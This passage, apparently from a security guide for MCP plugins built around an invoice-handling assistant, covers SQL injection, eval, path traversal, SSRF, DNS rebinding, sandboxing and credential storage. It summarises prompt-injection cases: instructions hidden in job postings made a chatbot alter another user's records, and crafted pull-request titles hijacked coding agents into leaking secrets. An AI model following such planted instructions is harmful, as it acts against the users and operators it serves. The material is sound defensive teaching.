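SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "issued_on", "amount": "total_cents"}
query = f"SELECT invoice_id FROM invoices ORDER BY {SORT_COLUMNS[sort_by]}"
```

This line joins strings, but every string that can reach the query comes from the programmer. An unknown `sort_by` causes an error before the database receives anything.

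Binding does not disable wildcards. In a search with SQL's `LIKE`, the percent sign matches any text, so a bound search term of just `%` returns every row. Binding also does not enforce access rights, so the query still needs the condition on `customer_id` to keep customer 17 from seeing other people's invoices. Values already in the database need binding too when a later query uses them, because a customer may have typed them originally.

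### When the model writes the whole query

Bound parameters can't protect a tool that accepts complete SQL statements, because the statement itself is the untrusted input. Developers built many such tools in 2023, when frameworks such as LangChain could turn a user's question into a query and run it.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested a LangChain chatbot on a small job site. LangChain's default instructions told the model to write a sensible query with a limited number of results, and the chatbot ran whatever the model wrote. Users could delete tables, change records and read everybody's data by asking the chatbot to do so.

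The researchers then added two rules to the instructions, one allowing only queries that read data and the other allowing only rows belonging to the current user. Both rules stopped simple attempts but failed against more careful wording. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a job posting, without using the chatbot. When one user asked about jobs, the model followed the hidden instruction and changed another user's email address. The researchers ran each of their seven attacks 30 times, and all but one succeeded every time. The exception, a posting that made the chatbot give a false answer, worked in 60% of runs on the version that could make several queries.

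The chatbot's database account could do anything, so the experiment measured how well a model works as the only safeguard. The study's four defences didn't all depend on the model:

| Defence | What it stopped | Average added time |
|---|---|---|
| Database role that can only read | All changes to data | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query to cover only permitted rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms |
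| Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms |
| Second model that inspects query results | Instructions hidden in the data | About 400 ms |

The first two defences are the most useful for plugin code. A read-only role blocks every change to the database, however an attacker words the request, but the attacker can still read every table the role can access. The rewriting program restricted that access by replacing each mention of a sensitive table with a subquery that selected only the current user's rows. Pedro and colleagues considered the second model only a partial defence because an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

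They modelled the rewriting on views, a standard database feature. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. Suppose the shop gives its support managers a reporting tool that accepts SQL. It can create a view without addresses or internal remarks, and an account that can read nothing else:

```sql
CREATE VIEW invoice_report AS
  SELECT invoice_id, status, total_cents, issued_on FROM invoices;

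CREATE ROLE report_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON invoice_report TO report_reader;
```

The tool must log in directly as `report_reader`, because if it logs in with a stronger account and then switches roles, a query can switch back. Stored functions also need checking, because PostgreSQL lets every role run new functions by default, and some functions run with their owner's rights and can change data.

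A read-only query can still overload the database or return enough rows to fill the model's context. The plugin should fetch at most a fixed number of rows and cancel queries that take longer than a few seconds. It should enforce both limits in its own code, since a query may be able to change a time limit that exists only as a database setting.

Customers may see only their own invoices, so for them the view would also have to filter by customer. A common design stores the customer's number in a session setting that the view reads. This works when the application writes the queries, but in PostgreSQL a query can change such a setting, so a model's query could switch to another customer. A separate database account for each customer avoids the problem but is a lot of administration for a shop. `find_invoice` and other tools with typed arguments suit customers better, because the developer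 has written their queries in advance.

The 2023 results are partly out of date because the study mainly used GPT-3.5, and current models refuse or alter many hostile requests. Even then, GPT-4 was harder to manipulate than the other models, though it withstood only one of the four attacks on instructions with added rules. This class of flaw persists, and *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) revisits classic web vulnerabilities in applications built around LLMs. The database's permissions determine what a successful attack can reach, whichever model is in use.

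### Code evaluation

Python's `eval` function runs a piece of text as code. It is tempting when a tool needs some arithmetic, such as refunding half an invoice:

```python
# Unsafe: runs any expression the model sends
amount_cents = eval(formula, {"total": invoice.total_cents})

# Safe: percent is a whole number from 1 to 100
amount_cents = invoice.total_cents * percent // 100
```

The formula in the unsafe line can use more than the name `total`, because Python adds its built-in functions automatically. Removing those functions does not make the line safe, because code can still reach much of the running program through the attributes of an ordinary number or string. Python has no setting that makes `eval` safe for untrusted text.

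The best repair is usually to remove the evaluation. Here, a percentage is enough. If users need formulas, the plugin can use a restricted parser. Python's `ast.parse` turns an expression into a tree without running it. The handler can then walk the tree, evaluate only numbers, the four basic operations and the name `total`, and reject anything else. It should limit the formula's length before parsing, because a very long or deeply nested expression can crash the parser. It should also reject powers, because even a short expression containing them can produce a number too large for memory.

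Frameworks once routinely ran code written by models. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) built a tool, LLMSmith, to find where they did this. It traced function calls through the source code of 11 frameworks, from the functions that application developers use down to dangerous ones such as Python's `exec`. In LangChain, for example, an agent that answered questions about tables of data had the model write Python and then ran it directly, so a user could choose a question that made the server run code of their choice.

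LLMSmith found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution (RCE), which lets an outside attacker run code on the server, and the other allowed reading and writing of arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Liu and colleagues then tested 51 applications that might have inherited the flaws and successfully attacked 17, one of them through SQL injection. The researchers chose applications that looked vulnerable, so this one-third success rate can't be generalized to all LLM applications.

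They doubted that conventional sandboxes would suit these frameworks, because sandboxes were large and strict limits could break features. But agents now commonly run code, and their designs normally isolate it. LangChain moved its data-table agent to a package for experimental features, where developers must explicitly allow dangerous code. Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its stated purpose is to run commands. The bytebot flaw counts because a tool for writing files also ran commands.

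Flaws of this kind have kept appearing. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities from systems built around LLMs to test whether models can repair them. The dangerous code also doesn't have to run immediately. He and colleagues list a flaw in Orval, which generates program code from API descriptions and did not escape text from those descriptions. An attacker who controlled a description could place code in the generated program, where it would stay until somebody ran it.

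### Deserialisation

Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted data back into objects in a program. Some formats can run code in the process. Suppose `export_invoice` handles large exports in stages and returns its progress to the model, which passes it back in the next call:

```python
# Unsafe: loading the data can run code
state = pickle.loads(base64.b64decode(export_state))

# Safe: JSON holds only plain data, which a schema then checks
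state = ExportState.model_validate_json(export_state)
```

Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects. Its data can include the names of functions for Python to call while rebuilding an object, so hostile code may run before the handler can inspect the result. JSON can hold only plain values such as text, numbers and lists. In the safe version, `ExportState` is a Pydantic class that lists the permitted fields and their types.

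A developer could keep pickle and add a cryptographic signature so that the plugin loads only data it issued itself, but anyone who obtained the signing key could then run code. With signed JSON, they could forge only the contents of an export's state.

YAML, a common format for settings, has the same problem in some libraries. In Python, `yaml.safe_load` builds only plain values, while other loaders can create arbitrary objects. Automated tools can find many of the unsafe calls. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned Python MCP servers with CodeQL, partly because it detects unsafe deserialisation.

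Attachments need similar care because many suppliers send invoices as XML, which allows a document to refer to external files. If `import_attachment` uses a parser that follows those references, a supplier's document could pull a file from the shop's server into its own text, and the tool would then return that text to the model. The tool should use a parser with external references switched off.

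### File paths

The pattern for `filename` permits no slashes, so a caller can't name another folder. Suppose, however, that accountants want to sort exports into subfolders of `/data/invoices`, and the shop allows slashes for them. The handler now has to make sure that the path stays inside that folder:

```python
# Unsafe: compares text
target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/data/invoices", filename))
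if not target.startswith("/data/invoices"):
    raise ToolError("Exports must stay in the invoice folder.")

# Safe: compares folders
ROOT = Path("/data/invoices").resolve(strict=True)
target = (ROOT / filename).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(ROOT):
    raise ToolError("Exports must stay in the invoice folder.")
```

Both versions first resolve the path to its real location by removing any `..` and following any symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. The unsafe version then checks only whether the result begins with `/data/invoices`, so it accepts `/data/invoices-private`, a different folder next to the permitted one. The safe version compares the path one folder name at a time and rejects that folder because `invoices-private` doesn't match `invoices`.

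The table compares the two tests on four joined paths, and adds a text test that skips the resolving step:

| Path | Text test, unresolved | Text test, resolved | Folder test, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/data/invoices/may/1042.pdf` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `/data/invoices-private/1042.pdf` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A path that starts in `/data/invoices` and uses `..` to reach `/data/payroll` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
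| `/data/invoices/old/1042.pdf`, where `old` is a link to `/data/archive` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The safe code also resolves the path of the permitted folder, because on some systems a path such as `/tmp` is a symbolic link. Comparing a resolved path with an unresolved one would reject legitimate files.

### The 2025 flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's reference server for file access, which many developers use as a model for their own, had both defects. The user names the permitted folders at startup, and the server is supposed to refuse access to everything else. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two ways around this restriction on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic fixed them in version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July.

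The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was the text-prefix test. *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes access to unintended files "where the prefix matches an allowed directory". The second, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links inside permitted folders, according to OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025). Both have a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. Under the older version numbering, OSV lists the prefix fix in 0.6.3 and NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* lists it in 0.6.4, but both recommend version 2025.7.1.

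The second flaw is more instructive because the server did resolve links and test the result. Beber prints the faulty function in *EscapeRoute*. When a link pointed outside the permitted folders, the code raised an "access denied" error. The same block of code also handled new files, which cause an error of their own because they have no real location yet. Its error handler took either error to mean that the file was new, so it checked the folder that contained the link, found that folder acceptable and approved the path.

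An attacker who could create links could combine the two flaws to read or write any file that the server's user could. Beber used them to run code by writing a macOS settings file that started a program at the next login. During the tests, Claude opened a folder that was not on its list of permitted folders, then pointed this out and said it might be a security vulnerability.

An error handler like this one should catch only the "file not found" error and let every other error end the call. Even that leaves a gap, since a link to a file that doesn't exist yet produces the same error as a new file. Python's `resolve` follows such a link to its intended target, so the folder test still works. When the file should be new, the handler can also open it in exclusive mode, which fails if anything at all, including a link, already has that name:

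```python
with open(target, "xb") as f:
    f.write(pdf_bytes)
```

### Checking the path that the program will use

Another file server, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail*, checked the path before resolving its links, and the function that read the file then followed them. An incomplete check in mcp-server-git caused a related flaw, CVE-2025-68145, which let callers reach repositories other than the permitted one. He and colleagues conclude that the check must use the same normalised path as the operation that follows.

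A tool that searches folders has to repeat the test for every entry. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a report by a self-described automated security researcher, describes a server that tested only the folder where a search began. The server correctly refused a direct request for a file behind a link, but a text search returned the file's contents. The reference server now tests each entry during a search.

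A dangerous path can also be hidden inside another argument. Lanhu-mcp, one of the servers in Sun and colleagues' study, extracted a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was numeric. Converting it to an integer would have removed the vulnerability.

Archives also contain file paths, so if `import_attachment` unpacked a ZIP file, it would have to treat each name in the archive the same way as a `filename` from the model.

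After a program resolves and tests a path, there is a short interval before it opens the file. Somebody who can change the folder then, perhaps through another tool or a shared drive, can replace a subfolder with a link. On Linux, the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option of the `openat2` system call removes this interval by making the operating system enforce the boundary while it opens the file. Hard links, which are second names for the same file, pass all these checks because they have no separate target to resolve.

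The containment test also ignores who is asking. All exports sit in `/data/invoices`, so a tool that read them back by name could give customer 17 an invoice of customer 18 without ever leaving the permitted folder. For customers, the plugin can avoid most of these problems by choosing the name itself:

```python
export_id = secrets.token_hex(16)
target = ROOT / f"{export_id}.pdf"
```

The handler stores the identifier, the owner and the customer's preferred file name in the database. When someone later requests the export, the handler looks up the identifier together with the owner, and uses the preferred name only as a label on the download.

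## Limiting what the plugin process can reach

When `import_attachment` downloads a document, the request comes from the plugin's server, which usually sits inside the shop's network and can connect to machines that outsiders cannot reach. A caller who supplies the address of an internal machine may therefore get back a page that the firewall was supposed to keep private. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a program send a network request to an address its operator did not intend.

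Many internal services require no login because their operators assumed that only trusted machines could connect. Another attractive target on cloud servers is the metadata service at the fixed address 169.254.169.254, which programs on the server use to look up their configuration and, often, to get temporary credentials for the cloud account. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services accept only requests with a special header, and Amazon's can require a token, so a plain download often fails. A tool loses that protection if it lets the caller set headers and the request method.

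Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes these targets in its advice to host developers. Hosts have the same problem because a malicious MCP server can give them internal addresses to fetch during login. The guidance also warns that error messages can reveal a network's layout. `import_attachment` should therefore report every failed download in the same words, because a caller who could tell "connection refused" from "timed out" could work out which machines exist.

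### The Markdownify case

Markdownify is an MCP server that converts web pages, PDFs and other files to Markdown. Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found that its tools for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube videos would fetch any URL and return the response. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-5276, with a severity of 7.4 out of 10.

Shi and colleagues reprint the code for web pages. The original handler checked only that the address was not empty. A patch added two tests, which look like this in Python:

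```python
parts = urlsplit(url)
if parts.scheme not in ("http", "https"):
    raise ToolError("This is not a web address.")
if is_private_ip(parts.hostname):
    raise ToolError("Private addresses are not allowed.")
page = fetch(url)
```

The first test is sound and rules out `file:` addresses, which point to files on the server. The second relies on private-ip, a small open-source library. A user commenting on that line objected that the validation was minimal and that Markdownify had inherited every bypass from the project it relied on. At least one bypass was already public. According to Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting private-ip package, versions* (2025), the library doesn't count multicast addresses, which reach groups of machines, as private. Snyk disclosed this in March 2025, two months before the Markdownify flaw, and lists no corrected version.

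The *markdownify mcp Report* describes two larger defects in the patch. The function tested only the text of the host name and never looked up its address, so `localhost` passed even though it refers to the plugin's own machine. The download function also followed redirects without checking where they led. In December 2025, Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) listed these defects as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-65512, again with no corrected version. GCVE now limits the original flaw to versions before 1.0.0, but that doesn't establish that 1.0.0 fixes CVE-2025-65512.

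For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the patch a "mitigation" rather than a fix. They examined 41 repairs to MCP servers, and 4 left the flaw exploitable.

### What address filters miss

Redirects are one gap in the filter. The caller supplies a public address that passes every test, and the server there redirects the request to an internal address. If the HTTP library follows the redirect automatically, the filter never runs on the internal address.

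The same IP address can also be written in many ways, including decimal, octal and hexadecimal forms. An address in the newer IPv6 format can contain an older IPv4 address, and such addresses got past the filter in auth-fetch-mcp, another plugin that downloads pages. The filter recognised IPv4 addresses only in their usual notation, but Node.js had already converted the embedded address to hexadecimal. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026) lists version 3.0.1 as vulnerable, while OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* lists it as the fixed version, so users should test their own copy.

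The plugin mcp-fetch had a similar flaw, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347*. URLs put IPv6 addresses in square brackets. The filter tried to look up the bracketed text as a name, found nothing and reported the target as safe. The HTTP client then removed the brackets and connected. A filter should reject any address it can't identify. MCP's guidance advises developers against writing this kind of validation by hand.

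The third gap comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. A domain's owner controls the answers and can make each one expire almost immediately, so the filter may look up a name and get a public address, and a moment later the HTTP client may get an internal one. The file checks in the previous section had the same interval between check and use. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-65513* traces a flaw in the plugin fetch-mcp to a check that ran once on the supplied text instead of on the address of the final connection. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, would require servers to check the address at connection time.

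A careful filter can close all three gaps. FrankMD, a self-hosted Markdown program, used to download images from any URL a user supplied. The fix, described in NewReleases' *akitaonrails/FrankMD v0.8.1* (2026), looks up the host and rejects the request unless every IP address returned is public. It then connects to the exact address it checked, without a second lookup. The program repeats this for each redirect and stops any download at 25 MB, because an endless file could exhaust the server's memory.

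### Allowlists and egress proxies

Even a perfect filter that blocks private addresses lets the plugin reach the whole public internet. Instructions hidden in a delivery note could lead the model to import a second document from the attacker's website and include the customer's details in the web address. The request itself would send the data to the attacker, whatever the website replied.

An allowlist of destinations limits both problems. If the shop imports documents from only a few suppliers, the handler can refuse every other host:

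```python
ALLOWED_HOSTS = {"files.supplier-a.example", "docs.supplier-b.example"}
client = httpx.Client(proxy="http://egress-proxy:4750", timeout=10)

def download(url):
    target = httpx.URL(url)
    for _ in range(4):
        if (target.scheme != "https" or target.port is not None
                or target.host not in ALLOWED_HOSTS):
            raise ToolError("Only listed suppliers are allowed.")
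        response = client.get(target, follow_redirects=False)
        if not response.has_redirect_location:
            return response
        target = target.join(response.headers["Location"])
    raise ToolError("Too many redirects.")
```

The loop allows up to three redirects and checks each destination before connecting. It also passes the parsed address to the client, so the check and the request use the same parsed result. `target.port` is `None` only for the standard port, which keeps callers from trying other services on a supplier's machine. The ten-second timeout applies to each wait for data, not to the whole download, so production code should also read the file in pieces and stop at a fixed size or total time.

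The allowlist should name hosts that one supplier controls, not the general address of a cloud storage provider, where an attacker can also open an account.

The `proxy` setting sends the request through an egress proxy, a separate program that makes outgoing connections on the plugin's behalf. For an HTTPS request, the plugin gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy checks the name, looks up the address, checks the address and connects to it. The plugin doesn't look up the address itself, so a changing DNS answer can't get past the check. MCP's guidance suggests Smokescreen, a proxy from the payment company Stripe that blocks internal destinations, and the NSA suggests Squid or tinyproxy with a list of permitted addresses.

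A proxy protects little if the plugin can bypass it, so the operator has to block direct outgoing connections with a firewall or container network, allowing only those to the proxy and services such as the database. This also covers requests the handler's author never thought about, such as any that `make-pdf` makes to fetch images, which don't go through the `download` function.

Plugins that control a web browser need this outer limit most, because one page can load images, scripts and frames from dozens of addresses. Syed cites public reports of SSRF in Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets models use a browser. The reported impact includes access to internal services and to websites where the user is already logged in.

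With HTTPS, the proxy can normally read only the host name in a request, so it can allow or block the payment API but can't distinguish a correct refund from a fraudulent one.

### Web pages that call local plugins

Plugins also need protection from incoming connections. An MCP server can communicate with its host over the stdio or HTTP transport. With stdio, the host starts the plugin and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so the plugin needs no network port. With HTTP, the plugin listens on a port, and any program that can reach the port can send it calls.

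A plugin on a laptop should listen only on 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't reach. Some developers use 0.0.0.0 instead, which makes the plugin listen on all the machine's network interfaces. If the plugin also has no authentication, anyone on the same office or café network may be able to run its tools. Inside a container, a plugin usually has to listen on all interfaces, but the user can publish its port only on the laptop's 127.0.0.1. The mistake is common enough that Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has a threat category for network binding and isolation failures. The NSA recommends regularly scanning company networks for such servers, since they may change ports.

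Listening on 127.0.0.1 doesn't keep out web pages, because the user's browser runs on the same machine. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading replies from another. DNS rebinding gets around this rule:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the browser loads it from the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page sends a request to its own domain. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the plugin on the user's machine.
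4. The domain name hasn't changed, so the browser treats the reply as part of the same website and lets the script read it.

The script can then list the plugin's tools and call them without involving a model. However, the request's `Host` header still contains the attacker's domain, and browsers also put that domain in the `Origin` header of the POST requests that MCP uses. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check `Origin` on every connection and to answer an invalid one with HTTP 403. It also recommends listening only on 127.0.0.1 and authenticating every connection.

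The `Origin` check can't replace authentication, because it rejects only a header that is present and wrong. Programs other than browsers usually omit the header, so another program on the laptop can pass the check. MCP's guidance recommends stdio for local plugins, or HTTP with either an access token or a socket that only certain programs can open.

Until recently, several official development kits left protection against rebinding off by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describes this setting in the Go kit before version 1.4.0, and Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* describes it in the Python kit. Both advisories concern unauthenticated HTTP servers that run on the user's own machine. The Rust kit had the same gap until version 1.4.0 in April 2026. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*, the kit now accepts only `localhost`, 127.0.0.1 and the IPv6 equivalent as the host name unless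 the developer adds others. That change made many plugins safer, provided that their developers updated the kit.

Other software leaves the choice to the operator. MCP Toolbox for Databases added a setting for permitted hosts in version 0.25.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-11624 Detail*, but the default still permits every host. Shi and colleagues found 4 DNS rebinding flaws and 3 SSRF flaws among 53 published vulnerabilities in MCP servers.

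### Confining the process

Every check so far depends on code that may contain a mistake. The operating system can limit the damage by refusing actions that the plugin never needs. The shop could start the invoice plugin in a container like this:

```bash
docker run --rm \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/exports,dst=/data/invoices \
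  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --network plugin-net \
  invoice-plugin
```

| Options | Effect on the invoice plugin |
|---|---|
| `--user` | The plugin runs under an ordinary account, not as administrator |
| `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges` | The plugin can't gain administrator rights later, for example through `sudo` |
| `--read-only`, `--tmpfs` | An attacker can't change the program's files, and temporary files can't exceed 64 MB |
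| `--mount` | The export folder is the only folder from the server that the plugin can open |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap`, `--cpus` | A huge attachment can crash the plugin but not the whole server |
| `--pids-limit` | A runaway program can't start thousands of others |
| `--network` | The plugin can connect only to what its container network allows |

Here `plugin-net` is an internal network with no route to the outside. It connects the plugin to the database, the egress proxy and a gateway that forwards calls from the assistant.

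The desktop agent bytebot ran its file commands through `sudo`. With these settings, an attacker could still have exploited its command injection flaw, but only with the rights of the account that ran the handler.

Mounting Docker's control socket inside a container can undo the container's other restrictions. Some developers do this so that a tool can start other containers. But a program with access to the socket can also start a container that mounts the server's entire disk, which amounts to administrator rights on the server.

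The container doesn't limit how long a call may take, so the handler must. The `timeout=30` in the earlier call to `make-pdf` stops that program but not any other programs it has started. A handler that runs complex converters should put them in a process group and stop the whole group, or run each conversion in its own container.

Containers share the server's operating system kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program escape the container. This risk is usually acceptable for a plugin with a few fixed operations. A tool that runs code written by a model should have a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine. The NSA also recommends built-in operating system restrictions, including seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux and AppContainers on Windows.

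Isolating the tools from one another limits the damage further. In the invoice plugin, `import_attachment` needs to reach supplier websites but not the payment API, and `refund_invoice` needs the reverse. If they run as two processes with different networks and credentials, an attacker who takes over the import process with a malicious PDF can't issue refunds from it. The shop has to maintain a second process, but I/O-heavy imports also stop competing with refunds for memory.

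In Shi and colleagues' study, only 2 of the 41 repairs relied on an isolated environment, while 36 changed the implementation or sanitised the input. Part of the reason may be that developers don't control how other people run their open-source plugins.

### Local and remote plugins

A local plugin normally runs with all the rights of the person who started the host. The invoice plugin needs one folder, but on an accountant's laptop it could also read private documents, browser data and the keys for other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious plugin can run any code once the host has started it, and the policy leaves it to whoever deploys the plugin to isolate it by running it with reduced rights.

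| | Local plugin | Remote plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rights | Those of the user | Those of an account the operator chose |
| Files within reach | Most of the user's own files | Whatever the operator has mounted |
| Targets of SSRF | Programs on the laptop, the home or office network | Internal services, cloud metadata |
| People affected by a flaw | Usually one user | Potentially every user |
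| Who can confine it | The user or the host's developer | The operator |

MCP's guidance recommends that hosts run local plugins in a sandbox with few default permissions and let users grant more, such as access to a particular folder. Hosts that offer one-click installation must show the full command and get the user's approval before running it. This prompt helps users catch obviously suspicious commands, but few can judge what an ordinary-looking package will do once it starts.

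A remote plugin keeps its code away from the user's files, a substantial advantage when the work doesn't need them. But it also puts many customers' data and the operator's credentials in one process. For the shop's invoices, a remote plugin is better because the database and payment API are already remote, and no customer's laptop should hold credentials for either. A plugin that edits files on a laptop has to run there, so its users depend much more on the sandbox.

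### What confinement cannot stop

A sandbox has to allow the connections the plugin needs. The process behind `refund_invoice` must reach the payment API. If injected text makes the model refund an unrelated invoice, the request goes to a permitted address with a valid credential, so neither the container nor the proxy blocks it.

The same limit applies to GitHub's MCP server, where a malicious tool could copy private content into a public repository. The tool could both read and write through GitHub's own API, which any allowlist for that plugin must include. Granting access only to the repositories the task needed would have prevented the copying.

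Confinement also doesn't hide a credential from code that runs inside the same process. An attacker who takes over the refund process can read the payment key from its memory. The egress proxy may keep the attacker from sending the key to another server, but the attacker can still use it to issue refunds from inside the process.

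## Keeping credentials out of code, logs and the model's context

The refund process holds a payment key, and the payment API accepts that key from anyone who sends it, so someone who finds a copy in a log file can use it. The plugin needs the key for every refund, but the model doesn't, because it supplies only an invoice number and an amount. OWASP lists token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its MCP Top 10, which is still in beta.

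### Issuing the key

The plugin should have its own key, which can create refunds but not, for example, change the shop's bank details. A common mistake is to reuse a key the shop already has, often one that can do anything in the payment account. A separate key also lets the shop disable the plugin's access after a leak without stopping its checkout. The test version of the plugin needs a different key that works only in the payment provider's test system.

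Each key should have a record of who owns it, what it can do, when it expires and which programs use it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends such an inventory for every service that an agent can reach.

Short-lived access tokens are safer than long-lived API keys, and plugins can get them through OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access. But many services don't support OAuth, so many plugins ask for API keys instead (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

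Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, counted the types of credentials that plugins use. He collected 5,205 open-source MCP repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify their README files:

| Credential in the README | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Static API key or personal access token | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Some credential, type unclear | 26.4% |

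The documentation for about 88% of the servers mentioned a credential. These figures are rough because the model read only the documentation, not the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 plugins. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential management, but static keys predominate by too wide a margin to be an artefact of the method.

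Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet and tested how clients log in to them. About 41% required no login, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. Skverer's earlier count covered a different connection. A server can offer its clients OAuth and still use a permanent key for the service behind it, so the higher share of OAuth doesn't show that plugins have improved since then.

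### Storing the key

The simplest mistake is to write the key into the program:

```python
# Unsafe: every copy of the source code contains the key
PAYMENT_KEY = "the-real-key"

# Better: the key is in a file outside the project
PAYMENT_KEY = Path("/run/secrets/payment_key").read_text().strip()
```

Developers often hard-code a key for a quick test and then commit the code. Private repositories are also unsafe for keys, since every employee, contractor and build server with access gets a copy. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which covers the previous year, 32.2% of internal repositories contained a hard-coded secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

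MCP has added another place where keys accumulate: the host's configuration file, which usually lists its plugins, the commands that start them and their settings. Many setup guides tell users to paste an API key or a complete database address, including the password, into this file, and users then commit it with the rest of their project. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them still worked when it tested them. The true number of working secrets may be higher, because GitGuardian cannot automatically test many kinds of secret. Google API keys were the most common type among the working ones, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%, according to GitGuardian's report page.

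Some hosts let the configuration file refer to an environment variable by name, so the file can be shared without the key. If the file has to contain the key, it should stay out of version control. A secret scanner that runs before each commit catches many of the keys left in files by mistake.

### Loading the key

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. It keeps the key out of the source code, and 79% of the API keys in Skverer's count reached the plugin this way. But every program that the plugin starts inherits a copy by default. If the invoice plugin runs as a single process, `make-pdf` gets the payment key although it has no use for it. The handler can prevent this by passing only the variables that the program needs:

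```python
subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/make-pdf", "--", source, target],
               env={"PATH": "/usr/bin"}, check=True, timeout=30)
```

Debugging tools and crash reports may print the whole environment. In an attack that *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls "Comment and Control", a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on automated build servers. The agents then leaked the secrets in their environment through the code-hosting site.

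Storing the key in a file such as `/run/secrets/payment_key` avoids the automatic copying, and the plugin can reread the file after the key changes. But any program running under the same account can open the file, and so can a flawed file tool in the same process.

On a laptop, the operating system's key store, such as the macOS Keychain or Windows Credential Manager, is a better choice. It encrypts keys on disk and unlocks them when the user logs in, so a stolen backup or a shared project folder doesn't reveal them. Other programs on the same laptop may still be able to read them. Windows lets any program running as the user read ordinary stored credentials. macOS can restrict a key to one program, but for a plugin written in Python that program may be the Python interpreter, which also runs other scripts.

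Ganesan describes malicious versions of the software package Nx that stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. They also searched for secrets by running AI command-line tools that were already installed.

For a server, a secret manager does a similar job centrally. It stores keys in encrypted form, checks which program is requesting a key, records each access and can replace keys on a schedule. The plugin must still authenticate to the manager, usually with temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service. An SSRF flaw that exposes those credentials may therefore also expose the payment key.

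A secret manager doesn't protect a key after the plugin has loaded it. Astrix's MCP Secret Wrapper, for example, fetches a key from a secret manager and passes it to the plugin in an environment variable. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but anything that can read the plugin's environment can still read the key.

### Using the key without holding it

A tool should never have an argument such as `api_key`. The model would need the key in its context to fill in the argument, and the host might then store the key with the conversation. Kenney and colleagues list other places where a key pasted into a chat can end up, including logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.

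A broker can keep the key out of the plugin too. It is a separate program that stores the key and adds it to each request after the request leaves the plugin. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this design for agents and describes how an MCP server can use it.

The egress proxy in the previous section can't add a key to an HTTPS request, because it can't read or change encrypted traffic. The refund process can instead send its request to the broker over the internal network:

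```python
# No key here: the broker adds it and connects to the payment API
response = httpx.post(
    "http://payment-broker:8080/refunds",
    json={"invoice_id": invoice_id, "amount_cents": amount_cents},
    timeout=10,
)
```

The alternative is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, adds the key and encrypts it again. It works with programs the shop can't change, but each program must trust the proxy's certificate.

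The payment API's address must be fixed in the broker's settings, since a broker that sent the key to any requested address could send it to an attacker. Only the refund process should be able to reach the broker, because any program that can send it requests can use the key. The broker can also refuse every request except refunds of up to €2,000. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar program for healthcare agents that limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

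According to Docker's *Credentials*, its sandboxes for coding agents contain only a placeholder credential, and a proxy on the user's machine overwrites the authentication header of each matching request with the real credential.

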